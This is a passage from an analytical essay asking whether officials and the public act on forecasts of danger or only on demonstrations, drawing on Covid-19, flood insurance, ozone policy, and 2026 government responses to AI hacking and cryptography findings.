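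Releases that stay on trend also don't resolve the objection that benchmark gains may not carry over to real work. Someone might be 90% sure that the time horizon will keep growing, but give only a 50% chance that such growth would bring similar progress in real work. They would then put the chance of both at 45%. More on-trend releases could raise the 90% to 99%, but the chance of both would still be below 50%. Researchers would have to measure how AI performs in actual workplaces to change the 50% estimate.

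### When doubt is a reason to wait

Even a person who thinks the trend will probably stop may have good reason to prepare for the possibility that it won't. A simple rule is that a precaution pays when

p × L > K

where p is the probability of the danger, L is the loss the precaution would avoid and K is its cost. If a measure costs 10 and would avoid a loss of 100, it pays whenever p is above 10%.

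People can disagree about p and still agree about what to do. In a November 2026 debate, Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, one that produces AI more competent than any human expert, at over 50% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). The AI researcher Ege Erdil put it at around 20%. Both thought society needed a serious plan. If the measure that costs 10 would avoid a loss of 100 in such an explosion, both should support it. If it cost 40, only Kokotajlo should.

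Waiting can be better than acting at once if people learn something in time to use it. With Erdil's 20% and the measure that costs 10, acting now has an expected gain of 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10. Suppose that after a year everyone will know for certain whether the danger is real. If the measure would still avoid the whole loss, waiting has an expected gain of 0.2 × (100 − 10) = 18, because the measure is taken only if it is needed. If a year's delay halves the avoidable loss to 50, waiting gains only 8. Relying on demonstrations is therefore sound when the warning arrives early enough to act on, which is harder to count on when capabilities grow fast.

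Narayanan and Kapoor reject setting AI policy by weighing the expected loss from a catastrophe against the downsides of precautions. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of earlier ones, but there is no comparable record for AI catastrophes, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. The downsides of precautions are also uncertain, and restricting powerful AI to a few companies might increase some risks. If extinction counts as an almost unlimited loss, this method can justify nearly any precaution, however unlikely extinction is.

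These are good reasons to distrust a precise answer, but governments still have to choose. A government that rejects the measure costing 10 is acting as if the danger were less than 10% likely. The objection is more useful when applied to K. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restrictions based on anticipated harm need a stronger justification than those based on demonstrated harm, and they give examples of how harmful the first kind can be. The United States once restricted exports of encryption software for fear of helping criminals, and encryption later became the basis of online banking.

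Kapoor and Narayanan themselves propose early-warning systems, whistleblower protections and mandatory incident reports, which they think would help whether or not AI turns out to be normal. LawAI, a legal research group, argues similarly for keeping options open, on the grounds that transformative AI may arrive within ten years and nobody knows what it will be able to do. These measures have a low K, so even a small p is enough to justify them. Licences for new models are harder to justify under the rule, because K is high and, in Kapoor and Narayanan's view, restricting access would delay the spread of dangerous capabilities by only a few months.

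## How people judged pandemics, climate change and ozone loss

Covid-19, climate change and ozone loss show how people judged earlier dangers, and much of what followed is now known. None is a close match for AI, because Covid spread far faster than AI improves, climate change is far slower, and ozone loss came from a few chemicals that companies could replace.

### Covid-19 and the cost of a week

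*The effect of large-scale anti-contagion policies on the COVID-19 pandemic*, a six-country study, describes the virus's early natural spread as almost perfectly exponential, because nearly everyone could still catch it. Small delays therefore mattered a great deal. The table shows three government decisions alongside confirmed cases. The figures for Hubei, the province around Wuhan, come from Route Fifty (2020). The figures for Italy and the first two for the United States come from *Exponential-Growth Prediction Bias and Compliance with Safety Measures* (Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar, 2020).

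| Decision in 2020 | About a week before | At the time | About a week after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China locks down Wuhan, 23 January | – | 444 (Hubei) | 4,903 (Hubei) |
| Italy announces a national lockdown, 9 March | 1,689 | 7,375 | 21,157 |
| US government issues distancing guidelines, 16 March | 213 | 1,678 | about 25,000 |

Italy's confirmed cases doubled about every 3.3 days in the week before its lockdown. If the government had locked down a week earlier, it would have done so with less than a quarter as many confirmed cases. The United States took no national action until mid-March. According to Medical Xpress (2020), it was then too late to keep the initial number of cases low, and Americans could only try to lengthen the doubling time. Confirmed cases are a poor measure of infections, though, and some of the American rise came from more testing.

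These dates don't prove that governments judged by the current level. The United States acted much earlier than Italy relative to its population, at about 5 confirmed cases per million people compared with 123. By then Americans had seen Italian hospitals fill up, which demonstrated what the virus could do. But on the day the guidelines came out, Imperial College London published a model that projected 2.2 million American deaths if nobody took precautions, and it reportedly influenced the White House. The demonstration and the forecast came so close together that their effects are hard to separate.

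The public also accepted drastic measures while there were still few confirmed cases. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, cite a poll in which one in four Americans opposed distancing in late March. By the end of that month, the US had about 200,000 confirmed cases, or one for every 1,650 Americans, so many supporters of distancing probably didn't know anyone with a confirmed infection. This counts against the idea that people respond only to dangers they have experienced themselves. It is weaker evidence that people respond to trend lines, because Americans had also seen the news from Italy and New York.

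### Whether understanding the growth changed minds

Lammers and colleagues ran three studies with American workers on Mechanical Turk in the second half of March 2020. In the first, participants guessed the total number of US coronavirus cases on each of five recent days. Their guesses rose almost in a straight line and were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. On average, participants underestimated the growth by 45.7%, and conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did.

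In the second study, a randomly chosen group first read three sentences warning them that many people forget the spread speeds up, and that US cases were doubling every three days. Their guesses curved upwards more than the control group's, and they supported distancing more (p = 0.019). In the third study, everyone learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then forecast the number 15 days later. Participants who first wrote down estimates at three-day intervals gave final forecasts 173% higher than those who answered in one step. They also supported distancing and a lockdown more (p = 0.024).

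People might underestimate AI because they don't know how fast it is improving or because they can't work out what that rate implies. Everyone in the third study knew the doubling time, but those who had to answer in one step still forecast far fewer cases than the others. If people treat AI the same way, telling them METR's doubling time won't be enough to correct their underestimates.

The effect on policy views is less certain than the effect on forecasts. *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures* reports a repeat of the third study with 128 German students in November 2020. The students who worked in steps gave forecasts 142% higher and were more supportive of limits on meeting other people (p = 0.037). But they were not significantly more supportive of closing restaurants, requiring masks or teaching partly online. With four independent tests, there is about a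 19% chance that at least one will fall below 0.05 by luck. The same paper suggests that 10–15% of the participants in the American study hadn't read the questions properly or had answered at random. Such answers tended to be far too high, which could have distorted the results.

For *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support*, Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020) surveyed 2,500 Canadians between 3 and 5 April 2020. Respondents were randomly shown the country's cases on a linear scale, the same cases on a logarithmic scale, or no graph. All three groups were equally supportive of staying at home and gave similar dates for a return to work. However, 54% of respondents gave staying at home the highest possible score, which left little room for a graph to raise support, and most had probably seen such graphs already. *The scale of COVID‐19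 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* (2020) found that the choice of scale did matter. A graph of AI progress would be new to far more people, so the Canadian result is a poor predictor of how people would respond to METR's chart.

Surveys that simply compared people's understanding with their behaviour also disagree. For *Understanding Exponential Growth Amid Pandemic* (2020), Podkul, DeLuca and colleagues asked 6,880 people in Chile, China, Italy and the United States in spring 2020 how long a flu would take to infect a city of a million if each infected person infected two others a day. They counted "three weeks" as correct, which assumes each person passes on the flu for only one day. If everyone keeps infecting two people every day, as the question seems to say, the number of people infected triples daily and the answer is two weeks. Even if both answers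 count, only 21% of Americans and 31% of Italians were right. People who understood the growth better were no more willing to take precautions, but people who were more worried were much more willing.

Banerjee and colleagues found the reverse in an experiment covering 43 countries. They paid participants for accurate predictions of case numbers in unnamed countries. Participants who underestimated growth more also reported taking fewer precautions. The error was larger in countries at a later stage of the outbreak, so experiencing exponential growth didn't seem to teach people to project it. But the participants weren't representative of their countries, and the countries differed in many other ways. Banerjee and colleagues also ran an experiment with 631 people in India that combined repeated forecasts with feedback and prompts to give a range. The bias disappeared, and self-reported compliance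 improved.

Accepting that a danger is large can also make people give up. Akesson and colleagues surveyed 3,610 people in the United States and Britain, who on average greatly overestimated how infectious Covid was. The more infectious people thought it was, the less willing they were to protect themselves, which the researchers call the "fatalism effect". A forecast about AI risk could have the same effect on someone who concludes that nobody can do anything about the danger.

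People also kept expecting fast growth after the epidemic slowed. In *How well do ordinary Americans forecast the growth of COVID‑19?* (2022), Fansher, Adkins and colleagues showed Americans five weeks of case counts. In late March 2020, participants' average forecast for 5 April was 270,000 cases, when the true figure was 341,000. In a second study ten days later, the average forecast for 16 April was 752,000, against a true figure of 678,000. The later data were closer to a straight line, and participants may also have learned from the news to expect explosive growth. These averages exclude people who misunderstood the task. In the first study alone, 400 of 1,198 participants gave an impossible forecast, such as a cumulative total that went down.

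In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19*, asked 140 British experts and 2,086 laypeople to predict the pandemic's impact by the end of the year. Both groups substantially underestimated it, but the experts were more accurate than even the most numerate laypeople. *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic* found that British health workers' forecasts in March were also more accurate than those of other members of the public. In the 2022 tournament, experts forecast AI progress more accurately than superforecasters, but both groups' forecasts were too low.

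Schrittwieser chose Covid as his analogy for AI because visible cases were few at first but growing fast. But some fraction of infected people would need a hospital bed, so anyone who accepted a forecast of Covid cases could roughly calculate the harm, whereas nobody can convert an AI time horizon of 100 hours into a number of casualties. A Covid sceptic in early March also found out within the month who was right, while a single doubling of AI's time horizon takes between three and seven months.

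### Floods, hot weather and belief in climate change

The world has warmed by roughly 0.2°C a decade since the 1970s. This warming is fairly close to linear, so people who aren't worried about climate change may still understand compounding. Public reactions to climate change are a better test of whether people judge a danger by their own experience. Personal experience is a poor guide here because the temperature changes more over a morning than the climate does in a lifetime.

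The clearest evidence comes from flood insurance purchases rather than surveys. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, studied American flood insurance over 18 years, using data on 643 large regional floods. After a flood, the share of homeowners with insurance in the communities it hit rose by up to 9%. It then declined steadily, and after nine years the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. When another flood hit the same community, the pattern repeated.

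The price doesn't explain the jump, because the federal government sets the rates and doesn't raise them after a flood. New information explains little of it either. Most communities already had decades of flood records and public flood-risk maps, so one more flood should hardly have changed anyone's estimate. If a town had five floods in 50 years, a sixth the next year would raise its estimated annual chance of a flood only from 10% to about 12%.

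By contrast, a resident who remembers only the past five years would put the risk at 20% a year after one flood in that time, and at zero once the flood is more than five years old. Gallagher finds that a model in which people give more weight to recent floods fits the data better than one in which they use the full record. People may forget, or they may move away and sell to newcomers who never saw the flood. Insurance take-up fell back faster in communities with growing populations, which suggests that newcomers are part of the explanation.

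Flood insurance take-up also rose in communities that stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one. The increase was a third as large as in flooded communities and lasted six years. Its size didn't depend on how far away the flood was or whether the two places had similar flood histories. Viewers seem to have responded to the coverage without considering how relevant it was to their own risk. If people respond to AI the same way, news of a dangerous system should have some effect on people who never use it, but less than direct experience would.

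Even at its peak, the effect was modest. If 30 of 100 homes had insurance before a flood, a 9% rise would bring the number to about 33. Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke cite estimates that more than two-thirds of American properties exposed to flooding have no flood insurance. Cost may be one reason. Gallagher notes that most homeowners pay 30–40% more than the programme's estimate of their expected damage.

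Studies of beliefs about climate change have found weaker and less consistent effects. Egan and Mullin (2012) found that for every three degrees Fahrenheit the past week was warmer than normal, Americans were about one percentage point more likely to see solid evidence of global warming. The effect faded quickly. Deryugina (2013) found no effect from unusual temperatures lasting up to two weeks. Those lasting between a month and a year did affect beliefs, but only among conservatives. Konisky, Hughes and Kaylor (2016) found that recent extreme weather slightly increased concern about climate change, but older events did not. Howe and colleagues reviewed 73 such studies in 2019 and found mixed evidence and at most a weak effect.

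Disasters can change how some people vote as well as what they think. Hazlett and Mildenberger (2020) compared Californian neighbourhoods before and after wildfires. Support for costly environmental ballot measures rose by 5 to 6 percentage points within five kilometres of a fire, and the effect had almost vanished beyond 15 kilometres. The increase was concentrated in Democratic areas and was close to zero in Republican ones. People who had seen similar fires evidently drew different conclusions about policy, as Democrats and Republicans did about AI in autumn 2026.

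These results support the claim that experience affects people's judgments, but they also suggest that the effect of a single AI incident would fade. Gallagher assumes that a community's flood risk stayed the same, so a homeowner who forgot a flood faced roughly the same danger as before. But if AI keeps improving, someone who forgets an incident after a few years will face much more capable systems than the one that caused it.

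### Ozone and action before the damage was visible

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the stratosphere. Sunlight would break them apart there and release chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Nobody had yet observed ozone loss from CFCs, so this was a forecast based on chemistry.

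Several governments acted on the theory that CFCs deplete ozone. The United States banned CFCs as a propellant in most spray cans in 1978, and Sweden, Norway and Canada introduced restrictions within a few years. Spray cans were relatively easy to start with because manufacturers could use other propellants or sell pumps and roll-ons instead. A precaution is worth taking when the probability of harm times the loss it would cause exceeds the cost of the precaution (p × L > K). Because K was low, even people who thought the theory fairly unlikely to be right could support the ban.

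International action was slower. According to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD)'s *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, the United Nations Environment Programme adopted a plan for research and monitoring in 1977. In 1981 it decided to draft a treaty, which led to the Vienna Convention of March 1985. The Multilateral Fund's *The challenge* describes the convention as action taken before the environmental effects were evident. But the convention didn't require anyone to reduce CFCs, which disappointed many people, according to IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*. The diplomatic history site ADST notes that the convention contained very little about emissions.

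Two months later, British scientists reported in *Nature* that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by more than a third. In September 1987 governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. On this timeline, a forecast was enough for national bans on an easily replaced product and for a treaty about research, but binding international cuts came only after scientists discovered the ozone hole.

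Sources disagree about how much the discovery of the ozone hole contributed to the 1987 Montreal Protocol. IISD says it spurred governments on. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later maintained that it had no direct influence on the talks, because scientists didn't yet know what caused the hole and the negotiators relied on models of the global ozone layer. EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* says a resolution from the Vienna Convention meeting made a quick response possible by allowing negotiations on a protocol to start. In 1986, DuPont, the largest CFC producer, came out in favour of international limits.

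The ozone hole may still have influenced voters and ministers who never read a model, even if negotiators left it out of their discussions. Scientists' models hadn't predicted such a sudden loss, so the discovery showed that the forecasts could be too optimistic. Growing worry was therefore a sensible response to the evidence as well as a reaction to a frightening picture. Later measurements tied the hole to chlorine from CFCs, and in 1990 governments agreed to phase out the main CFCs by 2000.

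Ozone loss is a partial counterexample to the hypothesis. Officials can act on a forecast, at least when acting requires little sacrifice, and they can prepare institutions before a danger has been demonstrated. The comparison with AI is weakest on what people would have to give up, because few people cared which gas was in their deodorant, whereas companies and governments expect enormous benefits from more capable AI.

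### How the risks compare

The table compares the three risks with AI. The entries for growth describe Covid cases, global temperature, ozone loss and METR's time horizon, which are very different quantities.

| Risk | Growth rate | Visibility | Delay between cause and harm | Reversibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covid-19 | Doubled every two to four days at first | Low at first, high once hospitals filled | Days to weeks | Infections can fall within weeks, but deaths are permanent |
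| Climate change | Roughly steady, about 0.2°C a decade | Disasters are visible, but their link to warming is hard to see | Years to centuries | Warming lasts for centuries |
| Ozone loss | Gradual worldwide, abrupt over Antarctica | Invisible without instruments | Years to decades | The layer recovers over decades |
| AI | Doubles every three to seven months | People see products and some incidents, but not most dangerous abilities | From almost none for a cyberattack to unknown for loss of control | Companies can withdraw a model but can't recall published copies, and loss of control could be permanent |

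A demonstration tends to give more warning when there is a longer delay between cause and harm. The ozone hole appeared before most of the skin cancers that further CFC use would have caused, so governments still had time to prevent them. The United States had much less time with Covid. Italy's outbreak gave it about two weeks' notice, because US confirmed cases reached Italy's 2 March figure only 13 days later. An AI system that can break into a hospital's network could do so the first time someone uses it for that purpose, so the attack would be the first demonstration unless a test had already revealed the ability.

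## What officials believe and what changes their minds

Officials sometimes learn about a dangerous AI ability from private tests months before the public does, so they may be judging a higher level of capability than voters are. A survey of local US officials shows how their opinions changed around the release of ChatGPT, and two episodes in 2026 show how national governments responded when AI companies reported new abilities.

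### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) covers surveys of 524 officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74%, and the share who expected AI's overall long-term effect to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. If the samples were random, each rise has a margin of error of about six points, so neither is likely to be due to chance. Republican officials, who were less keen on regulation than Democrats, moved towards majority support, so party loyalty doesn't explain the rise in support.

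The officials' views on particular effects of AI and on specific policies did not change significantly. This is odd, because someone who becomes more pessimistic about AI overall should expect at least some of its effects to be worse. Small changes may have added up. With samples of this size, the answers to a single question had to shift by about six points to be significant, so a dozen three-point shifts in the same direction could all have gone undetected. Officials may also have decided that AI was a problem without deciding what the problem was. Such an official would tell a researcher that they support regulation but might not vote for any particular bill.

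The design can't show that ChatGPT caused the change. The two surveys questioned different people, and neither had a comparison group that had never heard of ChatGPT. Officials surveyed in 2023 may also have been responding to the open letter calling for a six-month pause or to the wider discussion of AI. Pew's measure of public concern jumped between the same two years, so officials and voters were probably reacting to much the same events. If ChatGPT was the cause, a demonstration of current capability changed officials' long-term expectations, as seems to have happened with AI researchers.

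About half of the officials felt inadequately informed about AI, so they may depend heavily on whoever briefs them, whether a company, a campaign group or an intelligence agency. But local officials seldom see classified tests and don't negotiate treaties, so their answers are weak evidence about national governments. The paper mentions only one earlier survey of American policymakers' opinions on AI, in which Horowitz and Khan asked 690 local officials about adopting technologies such as self-driving cars and autonomous surgery.

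A stronger test would randomly assign some legislators to watch a live demonstration of an AI ability and others to read a forecast of the same ability. Researchers could then compare what the two groups said that day and how they later voted.

### Institutes founded on a forecast

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration at Bletchley Park warning that the most advanced AI could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute to test new models, and the United States announced one of its own. No AI system had caused a catastrophe, so these governments were acting on a forecast. But ChatGPT had come out a year earlier, and seeing what it could do may have made the forecast believable.

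The institutes were also cheap compared with the harm that testing might prevent, and testing a model doesn't oblige any company to stop building. A precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the probability of the harm times the loss it would cause, so even a government that thought catastrophe very unlikely could support an institute. The Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was also cheap and didn't oblige companies to stop production.

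In 2025 the British institute became the AI Security Institute and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as both governments put more emphasis on national security. The British institute had been measuring AI's hacking ability since 2023, so it could compare each new model with earlier ones instead of relying on the developer's claims.

Official assessments became more definite as incidents accumulated. Fox writes in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after the Bletchley meeting, discussed AI-assisted hacking in largely hypothetical terms. The 2026 edition described real cases, such as state-linked hackers who had AI carry out parts of an attack on its own. A scientific report should become more definite as evidence arrives, but a government that waited for the second edition before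 preparing would have lost a year.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. Anthropic limited early access so selected organizations could fix important software before attackers had anything comparable.

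Tests by Britain's AI Security Institute broadly supported the company. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up from earlier ones, in a field where performance was already improving rapidly. But the technology journalist Tom Quinn pointed out that the researchers couldn't tell whether it would succeed against well-defended systems.

In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reviewed the public evidence. Sceptics had noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks and had been released without leading to a disaster. Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview's jump in exploiting flaws was real and put the model about seven months ahead of the trend. It found the practical gain in discovering flaws unclear, because organizations reported many more flaws after they got the model but were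 also spending much more on looking for them.

On Epoch's estimate, an official who had followed the trend line in March would have expected a model this good at exploiting flaws around November, seven months after one arrived in April. Seven months isn't long for a government. If a health service needs two years to secure its hospitals' computers, it should have started well before April to be ready by either date.

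Officials also had earlier demonstrations to judge from. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, notes in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* that models had shown sophisticated hacking abilities throughout 2025, and that Claude Opus 4.6 was a notable improvement in February 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos was roughly what the trend implied for a larger model, but that it crossed a threshold beyond which such abilities become frightening. If so, a modest rise in capability across that threshold would produce a large rise in risk. People who judge by present capability notice the threshold only when a model has crossed it, while those who follow the trend can anticipate it if they know roughly where it is.

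Mowshowitz also writes that key people now believe warnings they had previously rejected. That is an impression, but a later statement from intelligence officials is consistent with it. In June, intelligence agencies from the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly warned of AI-powered attacks. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. They named no company, and told boards and executives to make sure their defences would hold up in a real incident.

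Officials based this judgment on a trend, but they published it only after a demonstration, more than two months after the announcement. They asked organizations to prepare but did not restrict AI companies. Anthropic itself imposed the clearest restriction of the spring when it limited who could use Mythos Preview. That decision may have impressed officials more than a forecast would have, because a company that holds back a product gives up sales.

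### Weaknesses in encryption

Encryption relies on mathematical problems that nobody can solve in a practical amount of time. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks that the company's researchers had found with Mythos Preview, none of which affected systems in use. More serious findings stayed private until December, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They wrote that they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

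The public statements leave out most of what happened before December. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, Axios, 2026) and *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Reuters, in Geo News, 2026), both news reports based on private sources, cover some of this. The NSA, the US National Security Agency, breaks other countries' codes and protects the government's own.

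| 2026 | What happened | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summer | AI companies and the US government began private talks about progress in cryptography | VandeHei |
| October | Anthropic paused its research on cryptography | One unnamed source, Geo News |
| November | Google brought similar work almost to a standstill | Unnamed sources, Geo News |
| 2 December | The NSA urged operators of national security systems to change their encryption sooner | Public statement |
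| 3 December | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the discovery | Named official |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI described their findings in general terms | Public statement |
| 6 December | Reuters reported that the NSA was considering rules for such research | Unnamed sources, Geo News |

Reuters' sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused cryptography research at the NSA's request. VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had complied. The New York Times had earlier reported a request to OpenAI and Anthropic. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, adds that the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team coordinating closely with it. The NSA hasn't confirmed any of this. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came close to confirming it when he said on a podcast that the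 government was right to decide how such research was done.

The companies withheld the dates of their discoveries, so outsiders can't work out how quickly the government reacted. If Anthropic stopped work in October because the NSA asked it to, the agency had acted at least a month before it warned the public.

The NSA publicly advised operators to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that should withstand attacks by quantum computers. On the same day, it and two other US agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Edoardo Persichetti, who has done research in mathematical cryptography, called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare" (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

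Ollie Whitehouse, the British agency's chief technology officer, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reported that Britain had learned of it from the United States through classified channels. Whitehouse saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (The News International, 2026) reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office also agreed with the NSA's assessment.

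### Why officials acted

The NSA requested a pause in response to a private demonstration, and partly to a projection. VandeHei reports that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. An official who judged only by what AI had already done could have waited for an actual break. Public pressure can't explain the request, because hardly anyone outside the companies and the government knew about the findings.

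The same agencies had also prepared for years for a quantum computer that could break much of today's encryption, though nobody has built one large enough. The NSA already had a deadline of 1 January for its move to quantum-resistant methods, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). Britain had told organizations to convert their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030, and Whitehouse estimated that post-quantum encryption already protected about 70% of British internet traffic. Much of the defence against the new weaknesses was therefore in place because officials had acted on a separate forecast about quantum computers.

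This history allows a rough comparison within the same setting. When the danger from quantum computers was still a forecast, the NSA set deadlines years ahead. After the companies reported actual weaknesses, it told operators to speed up immediately and reportedly asked for research to stop. The demonstration seems to have made a difference, although an official who followed only forecasts would also have hurried once the expected date moved closer.

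British officials learned of the same discovery and kept their timetable. Whitehouse used it to insist that the existing deadlines were not optional, because some organizations had exempted themselves by arguing that quantum computers might never arrive. British officials had accepted the forecast before the demonstration, but some of the organizations they advised evidently had not.

National security probably mattered a great deal too. In the autumn of 2026, President Trump was resisting a general slowdown of AI, while the NSA was reportedly asking companies to pause one kind of research. The administration can't have reached both positions from a single view of where AI was heading. Altman called encryption a special case because of the government's strong interest in it. That interest dates back at least to the 1990s, when the US government tried to control advanced encryption and eventually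 failed.

An intelligence agency may also have motives other than preventing harm. Some officials feared China could steal the companies' work, according to VandeHei. Reuters' sources said the NSA was considering a rule that would give it the first look at significant code-breaking results. A code-breaking agency could want that access even if it thought AI posed little danger to Americans. Its fast response is therefore weaker evidence of how officials judge risk than an equally fast response from, say, a health ministry would be.

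Briefing the government privately gave it time, and the briefers could offer more than a prediction, because experts can check a mathematical weakness for themselves. The NSA employs many such experts, and VandeHei describes it as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the leading models and handle an encryption crisis. Officials with a checkable result had little need to take anyone's word for it, unlike the participants in Menon and Zhang's experiment.

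VandeHei reports that the companies also briefed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute. The government had set up the institute because of a forecast, and it became one of the places where the government heard about a discovery. Some technology companies received briefings as well. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who wrote that the matter was "a big deal" but that he couldn't give all the details.

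Briefing, setting and demonstration came together in this case, so it can't show how much each contributed. The response to Mythos Preview involved a public demonstration and a security setting, since hacking is a security matter. It produced tests and warnings in public, whereas the private findings reportedly led to a pause. But the private findings also threatened encryption that governments rely on, which may be enough to explain the stronger reaction.

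Commentators disagree about whether the government's fast response was a good one. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the security researcher Soghoian (2026) argues that telling AI companies to stop research on cryptography is unwise and won't work, and that the government should brief cryptographers and let them speak. He told Reuters that foreign companies would do the work instead. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates hold for cryptography, the pause used up almost two-thirds of the American lead. VandeHei, by contrast, considers the government's approach smart and proactive.

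Secrecy also makes officials look slower to respond than they are. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes delays them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. The government was concerned about AI and encryption months before its public warning on 2 December.

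## When AI governance becomes politically possible

The US government apparently got companies to pause encryption research within months, through private briefings and requests. Passing a law usually takes longer, because legislators have to find time for it among many other problems and outvote those who stand to lose from it. If legislators and voters react mainly to demonstrated capability, they will tend to start late.

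### How attention becomes law

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon drew on 247 interviews with people in and around the US government to explain why some proposals pass after years of neglect. He described three largely independent streams: problems, which are conditions that officials think they should do something about; policies, which are proposals that specialists have worked out; and politics, which consists of elections, the national mood and pressure from organised groups. A change in the problems or the politics can open a policy window, a limited period in which a stuck proposal can pass. Someone has to connect a proposal to the problem before the window closes.

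American drug law is a good example. Supporters of stricter rules introduced a bill in 1933, but it stalled for years. In the autumn of 1937 a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, which contained a poisonous solvent, killed more than 100 people. By June 1938 Congress had passed a law requiring companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. Legislators added that requirement after the deaths, but they could act within a year because the bill already existed.

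Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) defines a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and that officials and the public learn of at about the same time. He compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that their effect on Congress's agenda depended partly on whether organised groups were ready to use them.

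Anthony Downs's *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) describes how public attention to a problem tends to rise and fall, a pattern he called the issue-attention cycle. People discover a problem with alarm and are enthusiastic about solving it. Then they realise what a solution would cost, and many lose interest or move on to another problem. The original problem may be no smaller by then, but agencies that governments set up during the enthusiastic phase often survive.

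If opinion follows demonstrations, Kingdon's theory implies that AI laws will pass in bursts after striking events, and that their content will depend on which proposals are ready. If attention lasts six months and drafting a bill takes a year, for example, only bills drafted beforehand will pass. Birkland's definition implies that some demonstrations will matter much less than others. ChatGPT was sudden and everyone could see it, but it did little obvious harm. The weaknesses in encryption were alarming, but officials knew about them months before the public did, so they could deal with them without public pressure. Downs's cycle implies that attention will fade between demonstrations even while AI keeps improving.

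All three theories come mainly from American politics, and it is easier to explain a past law with them than to predict a new one. An analyst can nearly always find some event shortly before a law and call it the cause. A fairer test would also include events that weren't followed by a law and laws that passed without such an event.

### Support without urgency

A lack of public agreement is not holding back AI regulation. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 American adults. An estimated 70% of Americans wanted a federal agency to regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and 51% supported a pause on some AI research, while 25% opposed it. Yet 72% said that in daily life they worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects.

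The second figure matters because support is different from salience, which is how much an issue occupies people's attention and affects their votes. Someone can sincerely tell a pollster that they want an AI regulator and never think about it again. A legislator loses nothing by ignoring that person, but may face an expensive opposition campaign after offending an AI company.

Support was still high three years later. In a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, reported in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 78% chose mandatory safety and security standards and 8% chose no regulation. The institute, which argues for AI regulation, ran the poll itself, and the wording probably raised support for standards. The standards option mentioned preventing bioweapons and loss of human control, while the no-regulation option left responsibility for illegal activity entirely to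 users. The respondents came from online panels that anyone could join. Concern rose steadily with age in this poll, whereas Pew found adults under 30 more concerned than those aged 50 to 64, so the figures for particular groups should be treated with caution.

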